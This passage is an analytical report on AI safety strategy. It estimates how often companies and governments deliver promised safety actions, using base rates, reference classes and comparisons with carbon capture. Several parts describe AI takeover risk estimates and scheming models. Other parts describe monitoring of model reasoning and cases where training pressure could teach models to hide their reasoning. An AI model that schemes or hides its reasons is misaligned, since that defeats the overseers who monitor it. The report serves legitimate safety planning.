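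| What the plan needed | Who had to act | By when | What arrived | What took its place | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for OpenAI's Superalignment team | OpenAI's leaders | Each quarter until July 2027 | Far less than 20%, according to unnamed sources | Alignment work spread across the company | Weakened |
| Interpretability audits that find most problems | Anthropic's researchers and leaders | The start or end of 2027 | Tools that mostly check for suspected problems | Behavioural tests | Open |
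| A pause whenever safeguards lag behind a model | Anthropic's leaders | Before each capability threshold | A delay of at least six weeks to one training run | Risk Reports and non-binding goals | Weakened |
| The White House commitments of 2023 | Sixteen companies | At once | Public evidence for 53% of indicators | Further pledges | Weakened |
| Safety frameworks promised in Seoul | Sixteen companies | February 2025 | Nine frameworks on time | Companies' own judgement | Weakened |
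| Monitoring and audits under the 2026 accord | Six companies | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Not yet known | Companies' existing checks | Open |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | EU legislators | August 2025 | The duties, with fines possible a year later | No substitute needed | Full |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | EU legislators and standards bodies | August 2026 and August 2027 | A postponement of 12 to 16 months | Nothing equivalent | Late |
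| State laws with audits or release bans | California and New York | No fixed date | Weaker laws | Published safety frameworks | Weakened |
| A federal frontier safety law | Congress and the president | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | No law | Reviews before release, backed by export controls | Open |
| A fast, coordinated response to the July break-in | Developers and governments | Before a worse incident | A two-week pause and one state's lawsuit | Company safeguards and a voluntary accord | Weakened |
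| A US–China limit on AI training | Both governments | 2029 under Plan A | A dialogue and an incident channel | Export controls | Open |
| An end to CFC production | Governments and chemical companies | Before ozone loss became severe | Limits from 1989, later strengthened | Earlier national bans on sprays | Full |
| Year 2000 repairs | Each organisation | 31 December 1999 | Most repairs | Standby staff and manual operation | Full |
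| First COVID-19 vaccine doses | Drug companies, regulators and the US government | January 2021 | Authorised vaccines in December 2020 | Restrictions on daily life | Full |
| Two billion COVAX doses | Manufacturers and rich countries | End of 2021 | 957 million doses | Donated doses | Weakened |

Eight of the twelve AI actions have come due. One was delivered in full, one is late, and six were weaker than the plan assumed. At least one party took real action in all eight cases, but institutions usually do too little.

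### What the full deliveries share

The next table compares the twelve actions that have come due, including those from other fields. A promise is precise enough to fail if an outsider could tell on a given day whether the institution had kept it.

| Action | Who had to agree | Who would pay | Date set from outside? | Precise enough to fail? | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 repairs | Each organisation alone | Each organisation, largely for its own benefit | Yes | Yes | Full |
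| First COVID-19 doses | A few companies, regulators and one government | Largely the government | Yes | Yes | Full |
| EU general-purpose duties | EU legislators | All developers alike | Yes | Yes | Full |
| End of CFCs | Many governments | Producers that could sell replacements | No | Yes | Full |
| EU high-risk duties | EU legislators and standards bodies | All providers alike | Yes, but legislators could move it | No | Late |
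| Seoul frameworks | Each company alone | Each company, cheaply | Yes | Yes | Weakened |
| State audits and release bans | Legislators and governors | Large developers alike | No | Yes | Weakened |
| COVAX doses | Manufacturers and many governments | Rich countries, by giving up priority | No | Yes | Weakened |
| OpenAI's computing power | One company | The company | No | No | Weakened |
| Anthropic's pause | One company | The company, while rivals carried on | No | No | Weakened |
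| 2023 commitments | Each company alone | Each company | No | No | Weakened |
| Response to the break-in | Many companies and governments | Mostly developers | No | No | Weakened |

Full delivery is most closely associated with how precise the promise was. Institutions fully delivered four of the seven precise promises and none of the five vague ones. A company loses little by missing a promise so vague that nobody can show it was missed. But institutions that already expect to succeed may also make more precise promises, because they have less reason to be vague.

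An outside date also seems to help. Three of the five actions with an outside date arrived in full, compared with one of the seven without. That one was the ozone treaty, which had no exact deadline. The EU's high-risk duties had a date, but the legislators who set it could postpone it.

The pattern for costs is looser. Where institutions delivered in full, the organisations that paid were protecting themselves, had something else to sell, faced the same cost as their competitors or received public money. OpenAI and Anthropic would have borne the cost of their promises alone, while much of the benefit went to everyone else. But the high-risk duties and the stronger state laws were not delivered in full, even though competitors would have faced equal costs.

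The number of participants matters less than the Oakland jobs programme would suggest. The ozone treaty needed dozens of governments, but its trade ban gave them a reason to join and stay in. OpenAI needed nobody else's consent to supply its own researchers with chips, but a company in that position can also reverse its decision without anyone's consent.

These patterns come from twelve cases, and whoever classifies the cases already knows how they turned out. If precision made no difference, all four promises that were fully delivered would still be among the seven precise ones about 7% of the time. If someone tries four unrelated features, the chance that at least one sorts the cases this well by luck is about one in four.

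### Reference class forecasting

A planner who wants a probability needs a way to get from a record to a number. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes a method called reference class forecasting, which turns Kahneman and Tversky's outside view into a procedure:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough to resemble the new project.
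2. Work out how the results in that class were distributed, for instance what share of projects went over budget by more than 10% or 30%.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Kahneman's school curriculum, which took eight years, shows what the procedure can add. His team members had privately estimated 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. He also rated this team slightly below average. He had known this when he made his own, much shorter estimate.

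Flyvbjerg helped the British government apply the method to transport. Based on his figures for past railway projects, a planner who accepts a 50% risk of going over budget should add 40% to the estimated cost, and one who accepts only a 20% risk should add 57%. In 2004 reviewers used these percentages to check a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added about 25%, for a total of roughly £320 million. The reviewers calculated that the budget should be £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80% chance. They thought these totals might still be too low, because the percentages were meant for projects further along in planning than the tram was.

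Planners may add less to their cost estimate only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than the planners of the past projects did. Flyvbjerg also expects the method to help little when people understate costs on purpose, because they don't want an accurate forecast. For that problem, he recommends independent review and penalties for misleading forecasts. The same problem arises when a company gains goodwill by announcing a safety pledge and loses little by failing to meet it.

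There is fairly good evidence that the method improves budgets. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, used data on 107 major projects and found that the average British overrun fell from 38% to 5% after the government made the method compulsory. Some of that fall is automatic, since a budget with an extra 40% is harder to exceed. The result suggests that budgets became more realistic, but it doesn't show that projects became cheaper. British projects also stayed within budget more often than their target required, while comparable American projects, planned without the method, fell short of that target.

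Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found mostly favourable results. They also note that a broad class such as "all roads" supplies plenty of cases but they vary widely, while a class that closely matches the new project may contain too few. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* describes a 23.6 billion kroner Danish railway project that missed its objectives even though its planners had used reference class forecasting.

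Critics who cite a low base rate could lead people to abandon an AI safety plan that was worth trying. One study in the review, which covered 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, found that the method would screen out some dams that lost money, but also some that were worth building.

### Carbon capture in climate scenarios

Climate researchers have had a similar dispute about their own plans. Carbon capture and storage (CCS) takes carbon dioxide from the exhaust of a factory or power station, or from the air, and stores it underground. If a power station burns plants, which absorbed carbon dioxide as they grew, capturing the exhaust can in principle remove the gas from the atmosphere. Researchers call such removal negative emissions.

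*The trouble with negative emissions* (Anderson and Peters, 2016) examined 76 scenarios with a likely chance of keeping global warming below 2°C. The scenarios assumed that companies and governments would remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere on a huge scale. In many of them, the amount removed was comparable to all the carbon dioxide the world could still emit. Growing the crops for this would typically take one to two times the area of India. At the time, only one large demonstration plant captured carbon dioxide from plant matter.

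Anderson and Peters traced this reliance on negative emissions to the models behind the scenarios, which often assume perfect knowledge of future technology and give less weight to future costs. Removing carbon dioxide decades later therefore looks cheaper than cutting emissions deeply now. They called negative emissions "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". They supported further research into negative-emission technologies, but wanted governments to cut emissions "on the premise that they will not work at scale".

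In reply, *The promise of negative emissions* (Lackner, 2016) objected that Anderson and Peters had no evidence that faith in negative emissions technology had delayed other emissions cuts. It compared the technology to a life preserver, which is worth throwing to a drowning person even if it may not save them. According to Geoengineering Monitor, Anderson and Peters answered that relying on the technology was more like letting someone jump into a torrent because a device nobody had yet developed might save them. Both views can be right, since a technology may be worth developing and still be a bad reason to delay other cuts. How much anyone should rely on it depends on how often such projects get built.

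Wang, Akimoto and Nemet (2021) studied 263 carbon capture projects undertaken between 1995 and 2018, most of which failed. They used a hazard model to estimate how the risk that an ongoing project will stop varies with features such as size. Each additional million tonnes of yearly capacity raised the risk by nearly 50%. If the effect compounds, a project three million tonnes larger has roughly three times the risk. This makes scenarios that need very large plants less plausible.

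Offers of public money were not enough to get most of the carbon capture projects running. The International Energy Agency's *Carbon capture in 2021* reports that governments offered more than $8.5 billion to as many as 27 projects after the 2008–2009 financial crisis, but less than 30% of the money was spent and only four projects were operating as a result by 2021. UC San Diego's *Why Commercialization of Carbon Capture and Sequestration has Failed* (2021) summarises an American study in which 80% of commercial projects failed and the credibility of incentives was a key factor. A passage quoted in the American Ceramic Society's *Obstacles and opportunities to commercializing carbon capture and storage* says that expensive flagship projects were especially vulnerable to "vetoes" when policymakers wavered. These projects needed one supporter to keep agreeing for years, as with OpenAI's quarterly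 budgets.

*Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* (Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell, 2024) used this record to limit how much carbon capture a scenario could plausibly assume. Until 2030, the limit depends on how many planned projects companies complete. From 2030 to 2040, capacity can grow about as fast as nuclear, wind or solar power did at a similar share of their markets. After 2040, yearly additions can be about as large, relative to the market, as they were for those technologies when they were growing fastest.

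Existing plants could capture about 0.04 billion tonnes a year, and companies planned to add about 0.30 billion by 2030. If a share *f* of the planned capacity fails, total capacity in 2030 is about 0.04 + 0.30(1 − *f*). The table gives the study's results.

| Assumption | Capacity in 2030, billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| 88% of current plans fail, as carbon capture plans did from 1972 to 2018 | 0.07 |
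| 76% fail, the historical rate adjusted for today's mix of industries | 0.11 |
| 45% fail, as early American nuclear plans did | 0.20 |
| Companies double their plans by 2025, and 45% fail | 0.37 |

The median scenario for 2°C requires capturing 0.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2030, and the median for 1.5°C requires 0.9 billion. Only 10% of the scenarios stayed within the limits in all three periods, and nearly all of those involved storing less than 600 billion tonnes by 2100. The more ambitious scenarios in the full set involved storing up to about 1,400 billion. Even if no project failed and carbon capture spread as fast as equipment for removing sulphur from power-station smoke once did, the limit would rise only to about 1,100 billion.

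Recent carbon capture figures fall between the middle assumptions. IEEFA's *How carbon capture failing capital discipline test*, from an energy research institute critical of the technology, reports that in Europe in 2025 developers cancelled 5.4 million tonnes of proposed yearly capacity and made final investment decisions on 4.2 million. That is a failure rate of 56% by capacity among the projects decided that year, though some approved projects may still fail.

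Kazlou and colleagues showed what several reference classes implied, so they did not need to find the one correct class. They lowered the historical failure rate only where data on different industries justified it. Their highest estimate for 2030 is about five times their lowest, but the range is still narrow enough to rule out most 1.5°C scenarios.

### Laplace's rule and the AI record

AI safety has far less data. Only eight actions have come due, and they have no common unit such as tonnes. One of the eight succeeded, but that record is too small to use directly as the odds. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. If *n* attempts have produced *s* successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

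The rule assumes that the attempts are independent and share one unknown success rate, and that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before the first attempt. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The table applies it to the eight AI actions and to all twelve actions that have come due.

| What counts as success | AI actions only | All twelve actions |
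|---|---|---|
| Full delivery | 1 of 8, so 20% | 4 of 12, so 36% |
| Full or late delivery | 2 of 8, so 30% | 5 of 12, so 43% |
| Full, late or weakened delivery | 8 of 8, so 90% | 12 of 12, so 93% |

Counting late delivery as a success raises the AI figure from 20% to 30%, which is reasonable only if the plan can still use the action when it comes. Counting weakened delivery raises the figure to 90%. An optimist and a pessimist can agree on every fact in the record and still give odds of 90% and 20%, because the optimist counts any action as a success while the pessimist counts only action that is enough for the plan.

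The 20% is also very uncertain. Under the rule's assumptions, there is a 90% chance that the underlying success rate lies between 4% and 43%. Starting with half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure, instead of one of each, would give 17%. A stricter judge might call the EU's general-purpose duties weakened because the Commission could not fine anyone for the first year. That would leave no successes and lower the forecast to 10%.

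More importantly, these cases are not a random sample of the actions that AI safety plans have needed. The AI cases are prominent and often controversial, so they probably include too many failures. The cases from other fields were chosen for their successes, which makes the right-hand column even less reliable. The AI cases are also connected, since the same few companies appear in most of them.

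The estimate also depends on what counts as one action. The table counts Anthropic's policy as a single weakened promise to pause, but the company also activated its ASL-3 safeguards, met its jailbreak-finding goal early and dropped its deadline for the ASL-4 tests. Adding these as two successes and a failure gives 3 successes in 11. Laplace's rule then gives 31%, or 38% if late delivery counts as success. These variations support a rough range of 10% to 40% for the chance that an institution delivers a demanding action in full, though it is very likely to deliver a weaker version. The lower half of the range is more plausible for an action that is expensive and has no outside deadline.

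### The choice of reference class

Any action belongs to many classes, and each may have a different record. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek has argued that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief.

For example, each of the six signatories of the White House accord has promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December. If this resembles the Seoul promise to publish a framework, which nine of sixteen companies kept on time, Laplace's rule gives each company a 56% chance. If it resembles the 2023 promise to protect model weights, the outlook is much worse, because companies scored only 17% on average for their published evidence. The table of AI actions gives 20%.

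The Seoul frameworks are the closest match for hiring the auditors, since both promises have a date and a formal step that is easy to complete. Even 56% may be too low, because OpenAI and Anthropic already work with outside evaluators. The record on model weights is more relevant to whether the auditors will get enough access to find serious faults. Forecasting these two events separately removes part of the reference class problem.

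*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the reference class problem for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. A weather forecaster can check thousands of past predictions to learn which ways of grouping cases produce accurate ones, but there are too few AI treaties to do the same.

When a new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, a forecaster who compares it with them is drawing an analogy. Another safety pledge by the same companies belongs with their earlier pledges. An agreement with China to limit AI training differs much more from the INF Treaty, so a forecaster can use the six and a half years that treaty took to consider what may go wrong, but not to estimate a probability.

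Critics of base rates are right that people can pick the reference class that gives the answer they want. But people who ignore base rates have at least as much freedom, because they can choose which details of a plan to emphasise, and Buehler's students show that this usually makes forecasts too optimistic. A forecaster can limit cherry-picking by naming the reference class before looking up its record and by also giving the results for the main alternatives.

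### Whether the past still applies

Political will, meaning how much governments and company leaders are willing to sacrifice to reduce a risk, seems to have grown in 2026. The US government held back a leading company's models in June, and Anthropic later voluntarily delayed training. If institutions have changed, a record that begins in 2023 may understate the odds that they will deliver.

Bayes' rule shows how much signs of change should raise the odds of full delivery. A 20% chance equals odds of 1 to 4. Suppose, using an invented figure, that the signs are twice as likely to appear if the next action will arrive in full as they are if it will not. The odds then become 2 to 4, or a 33% chance, which is a substantial improvement but still leaves full delivery less likely than not.

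A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Anthropic's delay and the response to the break-in are already among the eight actions, and both were delivered in weakened form. The June order is not among the eight, but it mainly raises the odds of further sudden orders, not of laws or treaties.

AI might help institutions move faster by drafting laws, comparing standards or checking compliance, but it would probably speed up only part of the work. Suppose a law takes 24 months, half for drafting and analysis and half for negotiations and votes. If AI makes the first half four times as fast, the law takes 15 months. But if AI also doubles the speed of AI research, a danger that was 24 months away arrives in 12. The law would have come just in time without AI's help, and now it comes three months late.

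### Forecasts that affect the outcome

Predicting that an institution will fail can help make it fail. Suppose two governments will each sign a treaty only if they think the other is at least 50% likely to sign. If both believe a forecast of 20%, neither signs, and if both believe a forecast of 80%, both sign, so either forecast would look accurate. Forecasters can't use the record of past treaties to decide which one to publish. Carbon capture has a similar problem, because investors who doubt that a subsidy will last have less reason to build the plant it was meant to pay for.

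This is a serious objection to publishing a low number for a treaty, but it applies less to other actions. A pessimistic forecast does not make a neural network harder to interpret, though it could discourage funders. Optimism can also do damage. Anderson and Peters feared that confidence in future carbon removal would weaken efforts to cut emissions now, although Lackner was right that they had not shown that this was happening.

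A gloomy forecast can also prompt people to prove it wrong. The US Senate committee's warning about the Year 2000 repairs may have done so, though nobody knows how much it contributed. The committee said what was missing while organisations still had ten months to act, which gave them more guidance than a prediction of failure alone would have.

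## Strategies designed around likely delivery

If an institution has only a 10% to 40% chance of delivering a demanding action in full, a strategist can look for measures that still help when the institution falls short, or try to improve the odds. Since 2025, several researchers have written AI safety plans that openly assume weak institutions. Others reply that no such plan is likely to be enough.

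### Greenblatt's four levels of political will

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorted strategies by how much political will they need, from Plan A, which needs the most, to Plan D, which needs the least.

| Greenblatt's label | What political will allows | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | A strong, enforced international agreement to slow down | Perhaps ten years |
| Plan B | A US government that treats its companies' lead as a top security priority | One to three years |
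| Plan C | A leading company that spends much of its own lead on safety | Months |
| Plan D | A few concerned people inside a company that otherwise carries on | Very little |

Greenblatt's Plan A covers any agreement of this strength. The AI Futures Project later used the same name for one detailed proposal, which Scott Alexander calls a wish list in *Introducing Plan A*.

Greenblatt initially estimated the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, at about 45% under his Plan D and 7% under his Plan A. By mid-2026 he expected Plan A to reduce the risk by much less, because the result depends so much on how well governments carry out an agreement. His newer estimate of the risk under a strong agreement is about 19%, though it uses somewhat different definitions.

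Those figures assume that the agreement exists. On the newer estimate, moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by 26 percentage points, but the AI Futures Project gives its own proposal, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. If the world otherwise stays at Plan D, that chance lowers the expected risk by only 1.3 to 5.2 points. Strategists therefore also need a plan for the lower levels.

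In autumn 2026 the leading companies were somewhere between Plan C and Plan D. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks of training time, and OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in the summer. Both used part of a lead for safety, but not most of it.

### Hobbhahn's minimum

In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, asked a question suited to these lower levels. He asked what a company should do if it expects to build AI by 2027 that can replace its best researchers, and will follow any safety plan that delays it by no more than three months. Hobbhahn thought nobody had published a good enough answer, so he offered a rough one in the hope that others would improve it.

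He deliberately assumed that interpretability would have no major breakthrough, governments would sign no major treaty, and developers would keep racing. He wanted at least two conditions met by the time AI could do a top researcher's job. The model's weights had to be secure against theft, and the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research must not be successfully scheming (pursuing its own aims while hiding them). Developers could then use that AI to help align its successors, much as OpenAI's Superalignment team had planned.

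A developer could carry out most of Hobbhahn's highest priorities on its own. For example, the company would keep a model's written reasoning readable, even if this doubled the cost of ordinary uses and raised the cost of high-stakes ones up to fivefold. Other AI systems would check the reasoning and the model's actions for signs of scheming. He would continue interpretability research but would not rely on it.

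Hobbhahn's assumptions have held up well. Governments have signed no treaty to limit AI, interpretability still plays a supporting role, and Anthropic's delay fits within the three months he assumed. But his minimum is harder to deliver than it looks. He asked for security at RAND's fourth level or above, which Anthropic's policy now only recommends to the industry.

Keeping a model's reasoning honest should be relatively easy. Developers mainly have to avoid rewarding or punishing the model for what it writes when it reasons, because that might teach it to hide its reasons. But Anthropic has accidentally made this mistake more than once. OpenAI's survey response for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported limited cases in some of its released models. OpenAI said it had fixed the cause and found no clear evidence of damage. So a plan designed for weak institutions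 still requires companies to take some steps, and they can fail to take even the easy ones.

### Frameworks without probabilities

Hobbhahn admitted that a better version of his plan would state how much risk the developer was willing to take. Companies' plans have the same gap. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five developers' safety frameworks in 2025 and found that none included a process for estimating probabilities. The essay appeared in a MIRI series in which contributors give their own views, not necessarily MIRI's.

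One proposal would have each company estimate the chance that it fails to anticipate a dangerous capability, that its tests miss the capability, and that its safeguards fail. The company would also state how much remaining risk it will accept. According to the proposal, NASA often publishes both its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would halt.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the three failures are independent and each has a 10% chance of occurring. If the company always puts its safeguards in place, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If the safeguards are expensive and the company delivers them in full only 10% to 40% of the time, the chance that something goes wrong rises to between 71% and 93%. In this example, improving the tests would help much less than making sure the company acts on them.

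Collman and colleagues give an example of a claim that needed a numerical estimate. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that it did not understand highly persuasive AI well enough to make commitments about it. The same policy required the company to make a compelling case that it had left out no threat that posed a substantial risk. Anthropic could have reconciled the two with a supported estimate that the risk from persuasion was below a certain level, but not by saying that it did not understand persuasion.

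The critics argue that publishing such a number would give other people something specific to dispute, even if, as some object, it would be a guess. They have a point, since even a wide range is more informative than an adjective. For example, when Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low" in September 2026, outsiders could not tell whether the risk had risen by half or tenfold.

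The critics also suspect that companies avoid numbers because honest ones would make further development look reckless. That motive is plausible but hard to prove, and the critics expect any honest estimate to be high because they already think disaster is very likely.

A year later, companies had made little progress. The index checked nine companies for a public "quantitative safety plan", meaning one that puts numerical limits on the risk that alignment or control fails, and had found none by 3 June 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI received the best grade for existential safety, a D+, and six companies failed. The Chinese company Z.ai said it had an internal strategy, so some companies may have unpublished estimates. Numbers alone don't make a plan good either, since xAI had numerical thresholds for a few critical risks and still received an F.

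### Six design rules

The cases suggest six rules for a plan that has to survive poor delivery:

1. Need few actors.
2. Pay the costs in advance.
3. Make the safe outcome the default if nobody acts.
4. Define the promise so that failure is visible.
5. Keep part of the benefit if delivery is partial.
6. Name the date on which another plan will take over.

Many of the cases fit the rules because the rules come from those cases. The exceptions are more useful because they show what each rule leaves out.

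**Plans that need few actors** are more likely to be delivered. Anthropic, for example, introduced its ASL-3 safeguards without anyone's help. But a company acting alone can also reverse its decision, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found, so the rule is safest for actions that are hard to undo. Once a company had repaired its payroll software for the Year 2000, for instance, it had no reason to reverse the repair.

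**Paying in advance.** In its original policy, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman and colleagues note that it later removed this promise, which none of the other four companies had made. A company can afford to wait for late safeguards if it has set money aside and doesn't depend on next month's sales. COVID-19 vaccines arrived sooner partly because companies and the US government paid for manufacturing before the trials had ended. An offer of funding may not lead to payment, however. Governments never spent most of the money they offered for carbon capture.

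Anthropic delayed training for six weeks in November 2026, even though it had dropped its promise to plan for a pause. It could afford the delay because it had just raised $81 billion on the stock market. Cash reserves may be more useful than such a promise, though the investors who supply the money may object to a pause.

**A safe default.** Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release an advanced model without a licence. Hashim and colleagues describe this as in effect formalising the Trump administration's current approach. A slow regulator would therefore delay the release, whereas under a law that only lets officials block releases, the developer could release the model before they acted.

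A default like this protects people only while legislators are willing to accept its drawbacks. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin automatically, whether or not the technical standards were ready, but legislators postponed them. A licensing agency with too few evaluators would hold up harmless models along with dangerous ones, and companies would soon ask Congress for an exemption. Congress could reduce that pressure by funding the evaluators before the licensing rule took effect.

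One strategy is to make failures to deliver visible. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 after finding that a model might have reached the "Critical" level in its framework. The clear trigger made it harder for the company to continue.

But a company can remove a clear promise before it has to keep it. The Future of Life Institute traced how Google DeepMind did this over several versions of its framework. At first the company wrote that it "would" put development or deployment on hold if its safeguards were not ready. In the next version, its response "may involve" a hold, and later versions contained no such commitment. Meta similarly replaced an instruction to stop at its highest threshold with one to "develop with mitigations".

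A better safety commitment would also limit how the company can change it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their safety frameworks within 30 days of making them. A company could go further and commit to waiting six months after announcing a weaker rule before adopting it, so that it could not drop a safeguard just when it was needed.

Some measures help even when institutions deliver only part of them. COVAX fell far short of its target, but the doses it delivered still protected people. An interpretability audit that misses many hidden tendencies would still lower the risk. Holden Karnofsky, who has written on AI strategy, prefers the term "playbook" to "plan", because "plan" suggests that failure is nearly certain unless several difficult things all happen.

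Some measures cannot follow this rule. If a company protects one copy of a model's weights and leaves another exposed, a thief will take the exposed copy. For these measures, a strategist should assume that weak delivery achieves almost nothing and choose the fallback accordingly.

A plan's replacement date, when work on the fallback begins, has to leave enough time to finish the fallback. If a plan needs federal safety duties by June 2028 and the fallback is a state law that would take a year, as SB 53 did, work on the state law has to begin by June 2027, even if Congress might still act later that year. After the EU's standards bodies missed their deadline, the European Commission took more than six months to propose a solution. An agreed replacement date might have saved that time.

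Setting a date for replacing a plan can encourage its opponents to stall until the date passes. Operation Warp Speed avoided this problem by supporting six vaccines at once, so nobody had to decide when to give up on the first. If the people in charge can afford it, running the replacement alongside the original plan is better than waiting for a date.

### A large, unlikely cut and a small, likely one

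The rules favour modest measures because these tend to need fewer people and cost less, but the rules do not establish whether a modest measure is worth more than an ambitious one. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 80%. A treaty would cut it by 60 percentage points but has a 10% chance of being adopted, while a law would cut it by 10 points and has an 80% chance.

The treaty has a 10% chance of a 60-point cut, so its expected cut is 6 points. The law has an 80% chance of a 10-point cut, so its expected cut is 8 points, and it looks better. The treaty would match the law if its chance were about 13% (8 ÷ 60), and at 20% its expected cut would be 12 points. The choice therefore depends on a difference of just over three percentage points in the treaty's odds, and the AI record doesn't allow estimates that precise.

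The answer also changes if small cuts in risk are not enough. Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 70% is a real gain if the danger comes only once, but each new generation of models may bring the danger back. The table shows the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the danger comes once, and if it comes three times with the same risk each time, assuming that any measure delivered stays in place throughout.

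| Strategy | Danger comes once | Danger comes three times |
|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 20% | 0.8% |
| Try for the law | 28% | 2.3% |
| Try for the treaty | 26% | 5.8% |

If people face the danger three times, the treaty is about two and a half times as good as the law, despite its low odds of taking effect. If the law takes effect, people face a 70% risk each time and have less than a 3% chance of surviving all three. If the treaty takes effect, the risk is 20% each time and their chance is about 51%. Someone who thinks AI will stay dangerous for many years therefore has more reason to accept long odds on a strong measure.

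A strategist could pursue both the treaty and the law, which gives an expected cut in risk of 14 points if the danger comes once and the two cuts add up. The expected cut stays the same if both measures depend on the same politics, but getting both or neither becomes more likely. If the measures are independent, there is an 8% chance of getting both and an 18% chance of getting neither. If the treaty can arrive only in a political climate that also produces the law, those chances rise to 10% and 20%.

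The politics shared by the law and the treaty matter more once the law's result is known. If the law passes, the treaty's chance rises from 10% to 12.5%. If the law fails, the treaty's chance falls to zero, so it can't serve as the fallback. A better fallback would depend on different people, such as a company that can secure its own models.

The two measures might also compete, because a weak law could satisfy voters and remove the pressure for a treaty. At the original odds, the law would still be worth passing, because it gains 8 points and could lose at most the treaty's 6. If the treaty had a 20% chance, passing the law could lose 12 points, and it would do more harm than good if it blocked the treaty. Whether small measures build support for larger ones or replace them is therefore important for AI legislation, and the cases include examples of both.

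### The case for raising the odds

In the example, raising the treaty's chance by one percentage point does as much good as raising the law's by six. This is a strong argument for trying to change what institutions deliver instead of planning around their weakness. The plans that assume weak institutions strengthen that argument. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at about 45% under his Plan D, and Hobbhahn compares his own list to fitting a car with brakes before anyone has considered airbags or seat belts.

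The head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, argued in 2026 that a lack of political will now limits AI safety more than a lack of research does. Companies do not use many of the safety practices that already exist. In ratings by the nonprofit SaferAI, the best company scored 35%, but a company that adopted every good practice found at any of its competitors would score 59%. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris has similarly said that about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, could remove much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or willingness to carry out.

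The think tank's head says US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate and that the ratio should be closer to one to one, but acknowledges a conflict of interest because the think tank does this kind of advocacy. When a reader objected that existing practices may not be enough, the think tank's head replied that using them would help people find out, for instance because incident reports would show where current methods fail.

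Political will seems to be growing. By mid-2026, about 40 of the 535 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and the number had been doubling roughly every five and a half months. At that rate, half of Congress would have done so by late 2027. But discussing a danger is much easier than voting for an expensive law, and only about three members had reached the higher stage of commitment the think tank's head was looking for. By December, the five main sponsors of the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills were seeking powers to block dangerous models.

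Election money has shifted too. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that the fund had received no new donations in the latest quarter, and that groups favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign funding. If other institutions respond to this pressure, estimates based on their behaviour since 2023 will understate how likely they are to deliver what safety plans need.

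Advocacy has delivery problems too. In a study of doorstep canvassing, conversations of about ten minutes shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small effect. One meeting with a busy official may achieve even less, which is why CeSIA's head wants several independent groups to repeat the same message. Richard Ngo has warned that raising awareness without a concrete proposal can backfire, for example by encouraging people to found AI companies that join the race.

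A campaign can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. Suppose it has a one-in-five chance of raising the treaty's odds from 10% to 30%. On average, it adds four percentage points to the treaty's chance, reducing risk by 2.4 points. Making the law certain would reduce risk by only 2 points. If the campaign had only a one-in-ten chance, the law would be the better choice, so advocates need evidence that their methods work.

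### Casper's permanent institutions

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, wants the AI safety community to concentrate on building governments' capacity, making companies more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters. He rejects the idea that humanity will succeed or fail at a single moment, and compares AI with nuclear technology. Engineers have largely solved the problem of making reactors and bombs do what their operators want, but the world is still in danger from nuclear war because of its institutions. He expects powerful AI to spread in the same way until some of the people who control it are reckless or malicious, and solving alignment would not stop them.

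If Casper is right, much of what institutions deliver late is still useful. A regulator that opens three years late can inspect models for decades afterward, just as the railway to British Columbia carried passengers after missing its deadline.

One of Casper's readers disagreed with him about the time available, arguing that today's institutional problems will not last because people have at most a few decades before AI far more capable than humans transforms institutions altogether. Another thought Casper was presenting a false choice. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses need both good containment equipment and rules that make scientists use it, and poor enforcement does not make the equipment a waste of effort. The same applies to alignment, since even a perfect regulator could not require a safeguard that nobody had invented.

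Casper's priorities are useful whether the decisive period is short or long, because governments need capable staff in either case. But permanent institutions take time to build, and someone who expects dangerous AI in 2028 cannot count on an institution that won't work well until 2035.

### Preparing before the will exists

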